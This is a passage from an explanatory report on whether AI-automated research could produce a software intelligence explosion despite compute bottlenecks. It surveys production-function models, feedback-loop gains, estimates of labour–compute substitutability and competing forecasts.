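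The routes still use some compute, since a model has to practise in the new environments and scaffolding has to run the model. Some also reach a limit early, since better kernels cannot push hardware utilisation past 100 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training consists of two necessary processes whose compute needs add up. Overall efficiency A then follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If the two start out equal and AI makes the second infinitely efficient, overall efficiency only doubles, because the first process still needs as much compute as before. They call the result a growth spurt. Davidson's strongest-link picture fits routes that can replace one another, but Amdahl's law better describes parts that every training run needs.

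### When experiments have to grow with the models

Davidson's strongest reply challenges the assumption that the scarce input is fixed. Researchers need compute to run experiments, but if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs to research, labour and the number of experiments, would then grow during an explosion. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever the value of ρ, so the maximum speed of research would rise as algorithms became more efficient.

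This works only if experiments on models of a given capability remain useful. Davidson acknowledges the sceptic's reply that researchers need near-frontier experiments, close in size to the largest training runs. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments, each 1 per cent of the size of its largest run, and then doubles its algorithmic efficiency. It could now run 200 experiments on models like the old ones. But if it keeps using all its training chips, its next large model will be as good as one that used to need twice the compute. An experiment 1 per cent of the size of that run takes as many chips as before, so the company can still run only 100.

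In Whitfill and Wu's version of this point, the number of near-frontier experiments is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. An algorithmic advance multiplies the effective amount of both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Efficiency gains therefore do not relieve the compute shortage if useful experiments must be near the size of the largest models. If researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed size, or from experiments that are an ever smaller fraction of the largest run's size, the gains do relieve it, and the objection that fixed hardware limits progress is much weaker.

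A company could avoid the problem for a time by holding its best model at the same capability and spending the savings on more experiments. Its AI researchers would become cheaper and more numerous, but they would not benefit from larger effective training runs. The company would presumably want a more capable model eventually, and that model would require larger experiments.

Davidson replies to the sceptic that small experiments may be enough. He also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments at the end of the past decade than at the start. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he says, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not.

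Other changes in the same years weaken this historical argument. The number of researchers grew quickly, which may have made up for the missing experiments. Larger training runs may also have produced part of the measured progress. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of work at the research group MIT FutureTech, attributes 91 per cent of efficiency gains to scale-dependent innovations when the results are extrapolated to the largest runs of 2025. If so, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of discoveries came from applying a few of them on more and more hardware. The past decade is evidence that near-frontier experiments do not alone set the pace of research, but it does not show that researchers could manage with a fixed number of them while everything else accelerated.

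The choice between the two ways of counting also affects estimates of σ. Whitfill and Wu find that labour and compute are substitutes when they count raw compute, and complements when they count near-frontier experiments.

### Work that has to happen in order

Even a company with plenty of chips could not do all its research at once. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams with the same idea are worth little more than one. Researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Experiments also have what he calls serial depth, since some computations must wait for earlier ones. If ten week-long experiments each depend on the result of the one before, they take ten weeks, no matter how many researchers and chips are available. More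 chips let a company run more such series at once, but shortening each series requires faster chips or some other technical advance.

Whitfill and Wu allow for duplicated work by raising total research effort to a power λ (lambda) of at most 1. With λ at 0.5, the maximum of 32 in the table would shrink to its square root, about 5.7. Trammell considers this kind of correction inadequate when research effort explodes, because enough effort would still make progress arbitrarily fast. He proposes that the tools available at any given time for dividing and coordinating work limit how much effort is useful.

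AI researchers might raise this ceiling considerably, since new copies can share code and experiment logs without first needing years of education. But Trammell, like Lambert, worries that they think too much alike. He suspects that a hundred copies of Einstein could have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did together. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents start duplicating each other's work.

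### How likely an explosion is despite the bottleneck

Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks, though he calls these numbers very tentative. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so better software would have to supply the whole increase.

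Davidson's report with Eth assumed ρ = 0, which he now thinks is probably a little too high. He expects the error to matter little in the early stages, while total research labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. The table supports this for a tenfold increase in labour, which multiplies the pace of research by 2.8 if ρ = −0.2 and by 3.2 if ρ = 0. But for a thousandfold increase, the figures are 10 and 32, so by the end of his early stage the choice of ρ changes the pace by a factor of about three.

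Ho leans towards strong compute bottlenecks but still gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. His and Davidson's forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest, and Davidson says he may not disagree with Epoch AI's overall conclusion. Both forecasts are personal judgements about the same unknowns rather than results derived from the production function.

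Such a forecast also depends on how fast algorithms improve now, since the formula gives only multiples of today's pace. Ho's best guess is that software progress cuts the training compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a 100,000-fold reduction takes five years at today's pace. Research running near the maximum of 5.7 times that pace could achieve it in one year, if ideas did not get harder to find. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the rate at threefold a year, in which case the same reduction takes about ten and a half years at today's pace and could not be achieved in one year even at the maximum.

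## Models of the full feedback loop and the forecasts made with them

A production function for research covers only the stage of AI self-improvement where labour and compute become research. In the rest of the loop, research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms yield more capable models, and more capable models do more research. Cunningham and colleagues give each stage an elasticity and multiply the elasticities to get the strength of the loop. If 1 per cent more efficiency adds 2 per cent to capability, and each per cent of capability adds 0.3 per cent to the rate of discovery, the loop has a strength of 0.6.

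These models build on a 1995 model without AI by the economist Charles Jones. In Jones's model, the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and on existing knowledge, which can make new ideas easier to find, or harder if the easy ones have already been found. Let s be the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate of efficiency rises only if s is above 1. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth in those industries takes ever more research effort.

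AI adds a second path from efficiency to discovery, and acceleration sustains itself if

s + d × c > 1

where c is the response of capability to efficiency and d the response of discovery to capability. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, progress continues but slows, unless somebody keeps adding researchers or chips.

### Putting numbers on the loop

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors that someone could measure. The loop gain, their product, has to exceed 1:

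loop gain = return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from efficiency

The return to research already allows for ideas getting harder to find. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Each year, efficiency has roughly tripled, staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold, and the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold, so the return is set at 1. Doubling research effort then doubles efficiency.

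They measure capability with the ECI, which rises across models by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the index as much as an equal increase in compute would. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each ECI point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to go about 15 per cent faster with the newer model.

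The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop gain of 0.56.

If efficiency doubles, the next model gains 4.5 ECI points, which raises research effort by about 48 per cent. Doubling efficiency again in the same time would need twice the effort, so the second doubling takes longer.

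Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and its result depends heavily on the inputs. They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But using Ho's estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year, instead of threefold, would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1. The table gives the loop gain for each combination.

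| Research speed-up over 16 ECI points | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2× | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. An average over 16 points can still hide a rise towards the end, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is increasing.

Even with a gain below 1, the loop amplifies the effect of continued growth in staff and chips by a factor that approaches 1 / (1 − gain), the same sum as for Yudkowsky's compiler. With a gain of 0.56, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. The roughly doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that could not sustain itself on fixed hardware.

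### How a shortage of chips weakens the loop

The loop gain can fall as AI labour becomes plentiful, because extra labour adds less when experimental compute stays fixed. If the production function has ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, 1 per cent more labour initially speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. This falls to 0.28 per cent after a tenfold increase in labour and 0.06 per cent after a thousandfold increase. If nothing else changed, a loop gain that started at 1.5 would fall to about 0.85 after the tenfold increase and 0.18 after the thousandfold increase. With ρ = 0, it would stay at 1.5.

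Inference compute matters because a capable model does little research if a company can run only a few copies of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates, based on work from 2023, that imply one extra ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. The effect on research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI agents. At 30 per cent per point, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on agents to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At 15 per cent per point, even the whole budget would fall just short. These estimates are old, and outsiders have almost no data on what companies spend on agents, but the calculation shows that the share is worth asking companies for.

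Better software can relieve this shortage, since faster inference lets the same chips run more agents. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an extra feedback loop, which could push the total above 1 even if the main loop alone stayed below 1. They think the extra loop is weak at present, because when METR tested agents on speeding up a small training run, progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

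A shortage of training compute acts at a different stage, by limiting how far gains in algorithmic efficiency raise capability. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless training compute also grows. They also give a reason to doubt that this limit would last. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger runs, and on fixed hardware they would have reason to look for a different kind.

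### Growth spurts

Even with enough chips, a growth spurt fades if AI speeds up only one of two necessary processes. If overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, gains in the second raise A by less as it gets further ahead of the first. When the two are equally efficient, a 1 per cent gain in the second raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. Once the second is nine times as efficient as the first, the same gain adds only about 0.1 per cent.

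Suppose the loop would have a gain of 3 if AI improved both processes, but AI improves only the second. The gain then starts at 1.5, so progress on the second process accelerates. Once that process is twice as efficient, the gain has fallen to 1 and the acceleration stops. Overall efficiency has by then risen by only a third.

Some spurts end at a physical limit instead. A kernel that uses 50 per cent of a chip's peak computation can at most double in speed. If that doubled the efficiency of the whole training run, it would give a one-time gain of about 4.5 ECI points, a little over a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

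Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as when an agent tries to make inference faster. Testing a new model architecture takes far more. A company could therefore see the easily checked parts of its work accelerate rapidly for some months and mistake this temporary speedup for the start of an intelligence explosion.

### When AI pays for its own hardware

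The analysis so far holds hardware fixed, but better models also bring in revenue that can be spent on more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run. If the chip could do a knowledge worker's job, it might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and investment in chip production would rise into the trillions.

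In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the economic loops add to the main loop, so if the main loop is at 0.56, the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.44 to reach 1. If the extra money went only into training compute, each ECI point would need to raise that spending by about 7 per cent. The required increase would be smaller if some of the money paid for experiments and agents.

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which makes seven per cent seem small, but most of the money they spend comes from investors, and nobody has worked out how much of the revenue growth is due to better models. AI's effects on the wider economy have been small so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

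The 7 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that money can be turned into chips without delay and at a steady price. A single company can come close to that by outbidding others for existing chips, but the industry as a whole can't, because it needs new factories and power plants. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

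A network model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) provides the mathematics for several loops at once. The stocks of algorithms, data and several kinds of compute all grow, and each can speed up the growth of the others. A table of elasticities records all these effects. One number calculated from the table, its dominant eigenvalue, has the same role as the total elasticity in a single loop. Acceleration sustains itself if that number is above 1.

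In a hypothetical economy with two stocks, software and hardware, the growth of each stock has an elasticity of 0.6 to its own level and 0.5 to the level of the other. Neither would accelerate alone, because 0.6 is below 1. Together they accelerate, because the matrix of elasticities has a largest eigenvalue of 1.1. If the stock of chips were fixed, software would have only its own elasticity of 0.6, and its progress would slow. Two people could therefore agree on these elasticities but disagree about whether to expect an explosion, because only one of them assumes that the stock of chips is fixed.

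The eigenvalue does not measure how long the process takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that models inspired by economics make runaway growth look easier than it is and neglect generation time, the time needed to complete the loop once. A better kernel can help the next experiment within hours, whereas profits invested in a new chip factory take years to produce more computing power.

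### Capable agents also have to be cheap to run

Most models of the loop represent AI progress with one number, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects to this implication in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that, if it were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

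Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that complement each other. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done per unit of inference compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks, and the amount of AI labour doesn't grow. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and the slower improvement limits its speed.

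The test is how many times efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07, barely above the required 1.

For capability he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do. He credits only 46 per cent of the trend to software and gets a return of 3.45. This condition would fail only if the horizon doubled more slowly than about every 15 months.

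When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of cases, and uncertainty about its growth rate accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the outcome.

That growth rate combines four estimates. Three are between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, which includes only gains that do not depend on larger training runs, is about 9 per cent a year. If that figure were right for a company with a fixed stock of chips, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07. This may be too low, because the estimate is for training and Tadepalli's model requires the efficiency of running models. The estimate still shows how much of the historical efficiency growth may have depended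 on growth in hardware.

His model leaves out experimental and training compute, so the 49 per cent applies only to whether AI labour could replace human labour fast enough if neither ran short.

### A year of progress after full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts later, at the point where AI can do all AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems of equal ability, thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, and that the stock of chips stays fixed from then on. They put the chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 per cent.

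They draw the inputs of their simulation from wide ranges. Automation speeds up software progress by 2 to 32 times at first, with a median of 8. The returns to research, r, run from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p, with a median of 0.3, measures how much extra parallel labour helps. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 3.4 per cent less time than the last. Software had recently doubled every three months, by their estimate, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. If r never changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into the next 11 months. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by letting r fall as software approaches its limits, so that in their median case progress accelerates for a while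 and then slows.

The 60 per cent forecast depends less on acceleration than one might expect. The forecasters attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to hardware, so software alone would need to make six years' worth of software progress to produce three years of overall progress. At a steady eight times today's pace, that would take nine months. Even with r at 0.8, where each doubling takes longer than the last, the first year would still bring about 2.4 years of overall progress, leaving limits aside.

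The initial jump is the critical part, and it depends on Davidson and Houlden's assumption about compute. They set the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute at 1, so a fixed supply of chips doesn't limit how fast research can go. If the elasticity is about 0.7 and labour and compute have equal weights, research can reach at most 5.7 times today's pace, slightly too slow to fit six years of software progress into one year. Their eightfold median doesn't rest on that assumption alone, because they based it on several sources, including surveys in which AI researchers allowed for limited compute. But the surveys were small, and the answers in one of them ranged from a twofold to a twentyfold speed-up of overall progress.

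Hardware affects r as well. Davidson and Houlden begin with 1.4, a measurement from computer vision, and raise it to 4 because better algorithms also make models more capable and because the measurement leaves out improvements made after the main training run. Fixed hardware then cuts the estimate by more than half. They reduce it to 3 because the compute for experiments would no longer grow, and then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer collect the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware offers. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns that worsen as software improves. All these adjustments are partly guesswork, and an r slightly below 1.2 would mean progress slows from the start.

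Training time changes the result very little. When Davidson and Houlden let developers use some of each software gain to shorten their training runs, the chance of three years of progress in one year stayed within about a percentage point of the original estimate. Ord's generation time would matter more for the most extreme outcomes. Infinitely many doublings in 11 months would require cycles of the feedback loop that take almost no time, which is impossible if every cycle includes a training run with some minimum length.

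### Forecasts for 2027 and a sceptic's estimate

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts calendar dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

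The group's model specifies how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Effective compute includes physical compute, so new chips bring the date closer even if algorithms don't improve. In Davidson and Houlden's forecast, by contrast, all the progress comes from software. The group first used METR's time horizon to set the compute requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at these companies. They estimate how quickly the part of that factor above 1 doubles, and extrapolate the trend.

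In the latest version, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50 per cent. They changed their minds because METR's findings about Anthropic imply, by their calculation, that AI already speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. They say they published in a hurry and may have made errors, but doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Mowshowitz takes the same evidence very seriously, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50 per cent.

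Naam is far more sceptical. He estimates that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger, which corresponds to a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 if he measures strength in the same way as Cunningham and colleagues. Their best figures imply that it needs to be only 1.8 times stronger. Uncertainty about how much AI helps researchers today could explain much of this gap. If the speed-up since early 2025 was 1.4 to 2 times instead of 4, Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a gain of 0.14 to 0.28 with the same hardware assumptions, which overlaps with Naam's range.

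His main argument is that every step of improving AI has diminishing returns, and that full autonomy would not remove them. He makes the same argument about adding more agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reporting that running more of them in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion with an economic model, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

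Naam also distrusts the time-horizon trend that Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project have used. In OpenAI's own research work, its models succeeded without help 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes in July 2026, about the same length as the average for the first seven months of the year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that this horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Tadepalli's calculation uses only the horizon's rate of growth, so a short horizon does not affect it, but his capability condition fails if the horizon takes more than 15 months to double. However, researchers may give better models harder and less clearly defined tasks of the same nominal length, which would hide some of the improvement.

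The forecasts differ for more than one reason. The AI Futures Project's forecast includes hardware growth and extends a recent acceleration, so its dates could be right even if the feedback loop would slow to a stop on fixed hardware. Much of the first-year jump in Davidson and Houlden's forecast comes from assuming that abundant labour can make up for scarce experiments. How long progress keeps accelerating after that jump depends mostly on diminishing returns, which are also Naam's main reason for doubt.

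However, the effects of diminishing returns and hardware are hard to separate in the data. If a company stopped buying chips and its discoveries slowed because they had depended on new hardware, the slowdown would look from the outside as though good ideas were running out.

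## Estimates of whether research labour can replace compute

In the growth models, forecasters choose a value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu instead estimated σ for AI research from a decade of companies' decisions about how much to spend on researchers and on chips. Their estimate was about 2.6 when they counted raw computing power and near 0 when they counted near-frontier experiments.

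### What companies bought as computing became cheaper

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company gets its research done at the lowest possible cost. The production function then implies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the average wage and p the price of a unit of computation. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using ten times as much compute per employee, σ is 1 and the split of spending between chips and salaries stays the same. If compute per employee rises a hundredfold, σ is 2, and if it only triples, σ is about 0.5. When σ is above 1, cheaper chips take up a larger share of the budget, because companies use them in place of people.

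The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu allow for lasting differences between the companies, so the estimate comes from changes within each company over time. Over these years compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even faster than the relative price of compute fell. The resulting σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 and a 95 per cent interval of about 1.9 to 3.3. Allowing for errors in the underlying data widens the interval to about 1.3 to 3.9, which is still above 1.

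In Whitfill and Wu's model, it matters a great deal whether σ is above or below 1. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of existing algorithms, F is research effort and λ allows for duplicated work. The exponent φ (phi) shows how much good algorithms help researchers find better ones. On a fixed stock of chips, a σ above 1 allows an explosion if φ + λ is above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. With σ below 1, φ alone has to be above 1. But then a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to start an explosion, which they find fairly implausible. (The model does not let better algorithms stretch the compute for experiments, as Davidson's strongest reply does.)

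### Why counting experiments reverses the answer

In the alternative version, Whitfill and Wu replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.2. Accounting for errors in the data widens it to about −0.9 to 0.7, which just reaches the manufacturing estimate that Epoch AI's researchers had used.

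The estimate depends on whether compute is measured as raw computation or as near-frontier experiments, because computation has become cheaper while those experiments have become more expensive. If the price of computation falls tenfold while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, a trial at 1 per cent of that run's size costs a hundred times as much as before. If companies keep paying for such trials, the trials take up more of the budget, which suggests that research labour cannot replace them. But when the same purchases are measured as raw compute, companies appear to be replacing expensive researchers with cheap computation.

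Whitfill and Wu did not observe how many experiments the companies ran, so they assumed a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute. They took the ratio from a report by The Information, a news site, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They warn that this version could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot.

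The fixed ratio also weakens the regression. The equation is supposed to explain research compute, which is always a third of training compute, but it also includes training compute as a control. This helps the equation account for 98 per cent of the variation in the data, compared with 86 per cent in the raw-compute version. Only headcount is left to provide information about σ. Algebraically, the estimate is the same as if Whitfill and Wu had tested how headcount varied with relative prices at a given level of training compute.

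They argue that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not change its result. This would be a good test if they had measured research compute separately. But they assume a fixed ratio between research and training compute, so the added control contains the quantity that the equation is meant to explain. A large change is therefore unsurprising even if the raw-compute version is correct.

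The raw-compute version could overestimate σ. Companies may have bought more computation because larger models worked better, not because chips had become cheap relative to staff, and the regression would count this growth as substitution. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training runs explains much of the variation in their data.

They repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. The table gives σ, with standard errors in brackets.

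| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wage levels in place of company wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

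Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but this holds only for the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. Even with a σ of 0.89, research on fixed chips could reach about 325 times today's pace if labour and compute have equal weights, or about 30 times if compute has a weight of two-thirds.

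The other data are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff as well as researchers. When a company released no major model in a year, Whitfill and Wu reused the previous year's training compute. Most of the wage data for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years came from company accounts, but the rest came from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. There are only 27 observations, although the years listed for the four companies add up to 25, and standard errors based on only four companies are not very reliable.

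The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with later evidence. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same factor everywhere, but such different figures make a constant ratio less plausible. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and add that nobody has established whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow.

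Even a σ of exactly 1 might not be enough for an explosion. In the appendix to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use growth figures for OpenAI to estimate a return to research of about 0.95, close to the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use. Compute has a weight of two-thirds, so if the number of chips stops growing and σ is 1, only labour's one-third share contributes to growth, and the return falls to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill also give estimates above 1, but the same correction brings all of them below 1.

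### What researchers expect

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies thinking 30 times as fast replaced each employee, which would multiply research labour by 900. The interviewees thought overall AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time experiments take as the main limit. One said experiments were already queuing for compute.

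In the production function with equal weights, a speed-up of 2 corresponds to a σ of about 0.5 and a speed-up of 20 to about 0.93, so the interviews leave most of the disputed range open. The conversion is approximate because the question was about overall progress, including progress from hardware. The scenario also favoured the AI researchers, since the company's stock of chips kept growing at the usual rate and the copies ran on additional compute. Forethought found the interviewees through its own professional contacts and warns that they probably expect faster progress than most researchers do.

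The interviewees disagreed most about how much compute researchers could save by choosing experiments better. One thought that many people already choose experiments very well, and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI researchers with better judgement could concentrate on those. The interviewees agreed more about small experiments, where faster coding would help a lot because writing the code takes up most of the time.

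Asking researchers how they would manage with far less compute could reveal more about σ. With equal weights, a fivefold cut would make research 1.8 times slower if σ is 2.58, 2.2 times slower if it is 1, and 2.5 times slower if it is 0.71. Few people could tell these slowdowns apart. A hundredfold cut would make research about 2.8, 10 or 26 times slower for the same values of σ, a difference that a researcher might notice. A company could also test such a cut, because it can take chips away from a team much more easily than it can give the team a hundred times as many researchers.

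### Experiments with compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill propose something close to this. They would give researchers random compute budgets and compare how much they discover. They would also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much progress comes from better data. Their proposal has a practical limit, since testing a method at the largest scale takes a full-sized training run, which very few companies can afford.

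In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed experiments that randomise the amounts of labour and compute among the sources of data they would ideally have. They suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents instead of human researchers. A simpler experiment would compare researchers' productivity with and without AI. METR (2026) says this would be ideal for measuring how much AI helps them, but that getting an accurate estimate this way is very difficult.

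The closest published experiment, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), keeps the compute budget fixed and changes the researcher. It tests how well people and AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. Participants don't write code. Instead, a separate AI agent, the same one in every test, runs the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip with a budget of 40 hours of chip time. The eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and fine-tuning models. At least two human experts attempted each task, and their best attempt became the standard for comparison.

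The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts with 2.3 times less chip time, at about a thirtieth of the average cost. The 95 per cent interval for this ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small. If every experiment at an AI company became 2.3 times as informative, the maximum speed of research would rise by the same factor, whatever the value of σ.

Among the leading models, the saving in chip time has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in what they call a naive substitution, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. But they also measured how good the final results were, regardless of how soon each model reached them. By that measure, the models' performance has doubled every 14.6 months, with no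 recent acceleration.

The tasks may also favour AI, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Every experiment fits on one chip, so the test leaves out the near-frontier experiments that Whitfill and Wu's two versions disagree about. Each participant also ran one experiment at a time, so a 2.3-fold saving means finishing in less than half the time on the same chip. It does not show that the work would need less than half the chips.

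Estimating σ requires varying both compute and the researcher. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, makes this possible. Each agent has a compute budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and the experimenter can change the total while keeping everything else the same.

At least some agents have trouble using a larger budget. In *ResearchGym* (February 2026), a test on real AI research problems, most of the gains came early and progress typically levelled off after about nine hours. After that, agents spent more of their compute on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments. Progress levelled off because these agents were losing track of their own work, so the result doesn't show that extra compute has little value in research. Stronger agents might get much more out of the same budget.

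### Developers with too few chips

A company with as many staff as a rival but a sixteenth of the chips has sixteen times as many researchers per chip. Chinese AI companies are in roughly this position, so their progress is a small, uncontrolled version of the experiment Ho and Whitfill want.

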